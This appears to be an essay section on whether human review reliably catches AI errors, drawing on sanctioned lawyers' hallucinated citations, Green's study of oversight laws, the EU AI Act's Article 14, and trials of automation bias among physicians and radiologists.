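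Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 statements, 50 of them wrong. A trusting reviewer who accepts 99% of the correct statements and catches 20% of the wrong ones lets 40 errors through and rejects about 10 correct statements. A suspicious reviewer who accepts 80% of the correct statements and catches 90% of the wrong ones lets only five errors through but rejects 190 correct statements. Which reviewer is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In a brief, one invented case can bring a sanction, while leaving out a real case often does little harm if others support the same point.

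Careful reading helps catch errors in the text, but not the omissions Williams warns about, such as a missing precedent. Omissions matter at least as much outside law. A doctor may confirm that every sentence in an AI summary of a patient's records is true and still not learn that the summary left out an allergy.

Williams mainly criticises New York's institutions for prescribing procedures such as training and checklists because they lack evidence. In their documents, the institutions even tell legal aid organisations to establish their own error rates. The court system approves AI tools for its staff, but approval means a tool is technologically safe to use, not that it suits any particular task.

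One of Williams's examples is weaker than the general argument. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi case, a lawyer filed hallucinations even though the firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. Williams objects that the policy did not specify how much verification the tool and task required, but a lawyer does not need to know a tool's error rate to know that a cited case should exist.

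Williams finds good evidence in one area of legal technology, technology-assisted review, where software searches a large set of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. Lawyers label a sample by hand and measure what share of the relevant documents the software found. Courts have accepted this method for more than a decade. It works because the set of documents is fixed, labelling a sample is affordable, and the legal standard is a rate.

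Many AI systems outside law, such as those that sort medical scans or flag suspicious payments, have similar features, so their owners could measure errors in much the same way. Williams considers errors in generated text harder to measure because each document is unique. That does make it harder to measure whether arguments are sound, but researchers can still count specific errors across many documents, as Liu and colleagues did with ChatGPT's citations.

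### Laws that require human oversight

Human oversight of government algorithms drew similar criticism before ChatGPT. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Some policies restrict decisions made by an algorithm alone, but an agency can comply by having someone approve each result without thinking. Others let officials overrule the algorithm, but officials often misjudge when to do so. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. Police in London trusted the algorithm too much, judging facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The strictest policies require "meaningful" oversight, but none of them defines it.

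Green concludes that most evidence shows people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The requirement then does harm, because it makes a flawed tool seem safe and shifts blame from vendors and agency leaders to frontline staff. Green would make agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it.

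Lawyers' failures support only part of this argument. Most sanctioned lawyers could have caught an invented case but never looked it up, whereas an official often cannot tell that a prediction is wrong. Better incentives or procedures could therefore help lawyers much more than officials. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

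Blame also depends on who chose the tool. Matthew Reeves, the partner who added ChatGPT's citations in *Johnson v. Dunn*, broke his firm's policy by using the tool, so it was fair to hold him responsible. A caseworker who has to use the agency's software and process a fixed number of files a day has much less control over whether they can review its output.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the article, overseers should be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest goal, since many sanctioned lawyers already knew that AI invents cases and still didn't check its output.

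Article 14 does not apply yet, so there is no record of whether it improves oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets December 2, 2027 as the starting date for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The regulation also relaxed organisations' duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and now requires them to take measures to support that understanding.

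### Doctors with AI training

Doctors are a useful comparison because, like lawyers, they have professional training and serious responsibilities, but they usually cannot look up the right diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

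For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Doctors who did not know each participant's group scored the answers. The average score was 84.9% for participants given error-free recommendations and 73.3% for those given the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases would be about 28 points.

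The trial shows that training did not fully protect these doctors from bad AI advice, but it had no group working without AI, so it did not measure how much worse they did than they would have done alone. A doctor who recognised and ignored a bad recommendation would still have lacked the correct one that the other group received, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice.

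*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that tested whether experience helps. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
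|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment measured trust in a supposed AI product, so its figures do not apply directly to hospitals.

Other medical trials are more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical AI system. Cardiologists overseeing it usually noticed hallucinations, and the combination led to fewer errors overall. This is good evidence that experts can review AI output successfully, though counts based on the doctors' own reports would omit hallucinations they missed.

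*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* found that doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of kidney cases with AI help, compared with 37.2% without it. The AI rarely led them to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. But GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%, so the doctors often failed to adopt its correct answers. Making them more suspicious of the AI might have lowered their scores. A hospital that punished doctors only for accepting AI errors, much as courts punish lawyers, could encourage them to reject useful advice.

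### Whether most lawyers check

The court cases may also make human review in law look worse than it is. Charlotin started the database to find out whether hallucinations were an issue, and Robert reports the conclusion that they are not a major problem. The great majority of lawyers may check their citations and therefore not appear in the database.

AI-assisted drafting seems much more common than sanctions. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share with text that detection software flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. But such software makes mistakes, many filers have no lawyer, and complaints, which set out a plaintiff's claims, usually cite few cases. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many lawyers used AI for legal research and then checked the results.

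The number of rulings is weak evidence of how many briefs go unchecked, as a rough calculation shows. Charlotin's list has 1,390 rulings from 2026. If more than half concern people without lawyers, as in the database overall, at most about 700 concern lawyers. The table uses invented detection rates to estimate how many unchecked briefs would produce 700 rulings, assuming 30 citations per brief and independent errors.

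| Share of the tool's citations that are false | Unchecked briefs if 1 in 10 faulty briefs leads to a ruling | Unchecked briefs if 1 in 100 does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 15 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 27,000 | 270,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 240,000 | 2.4 million |

The same number of rulings is compatible with either 8,000 or 2.4 million unchecked briefs worldwide. New York alone has more than 193,000 resident lawyers, so the lower total would suggest that nearly all lawyers either check their citations or don't rely on AI for them. The higher total would suggest that skipping the check is common but usually goes unnoticed because the tools make few errors.

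### Which lessons carry over

Knowing the risk is probably not enough to ensure careful review in many fields, because the same problem appears among lawyers, trained doctors and participants in laboratory experiments. An employer who responds to AI errors only with a warning or a course should expect some reviewers to keep missing them.

Failures of delegation should also occur outside law, since little about them is specific to legal work. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, lawyers at two firms each assumed somebody else had checked an outline, and most of them did not know AI had helped to write it. The same could happen with a hospital report or a company's accounts. In any of these settings, it would help to name the person who must check, tell them which parts came from AI, and allow time for the check when calculating what an AI tool will save.

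Employers can also test their reviewers in a way that courts cannot easily test lawyers. A hospital or agency could mix past cases with known answers into a reviewer's work, attach a wrong AI recommendation to some of them, and measure both of Williams's rates. It would need safeguards to keep the planted errors from affecting real decisions. The test would provide the evidence that Green wants before an agency relies on human oversight.

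Penalties are harder to transfer to other kinds of AI review. They deter only if somebody is likely to discover the error and can show that the reviewer should have caught it. An invented case citation meets both conditions. A wrong prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend may never come to light, especially if the judge detains the defendant. Even if it does, the judge may have had no way to recognise it at the time. Punishing the reviewer for such an error would not improve the review.

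Courts also have other people who may catch what the reviewer misses. Liu and colleagues point out that when filers do not verify their citations, the work shifts to opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges. When an agency wrongly refuses someone a benefit, that person may not know that an algorithm was involved, and Green notes that many people lack the means or knowledge to request a human review. In these cases, the official who approves the algorithm's result may be the last person to look at it.
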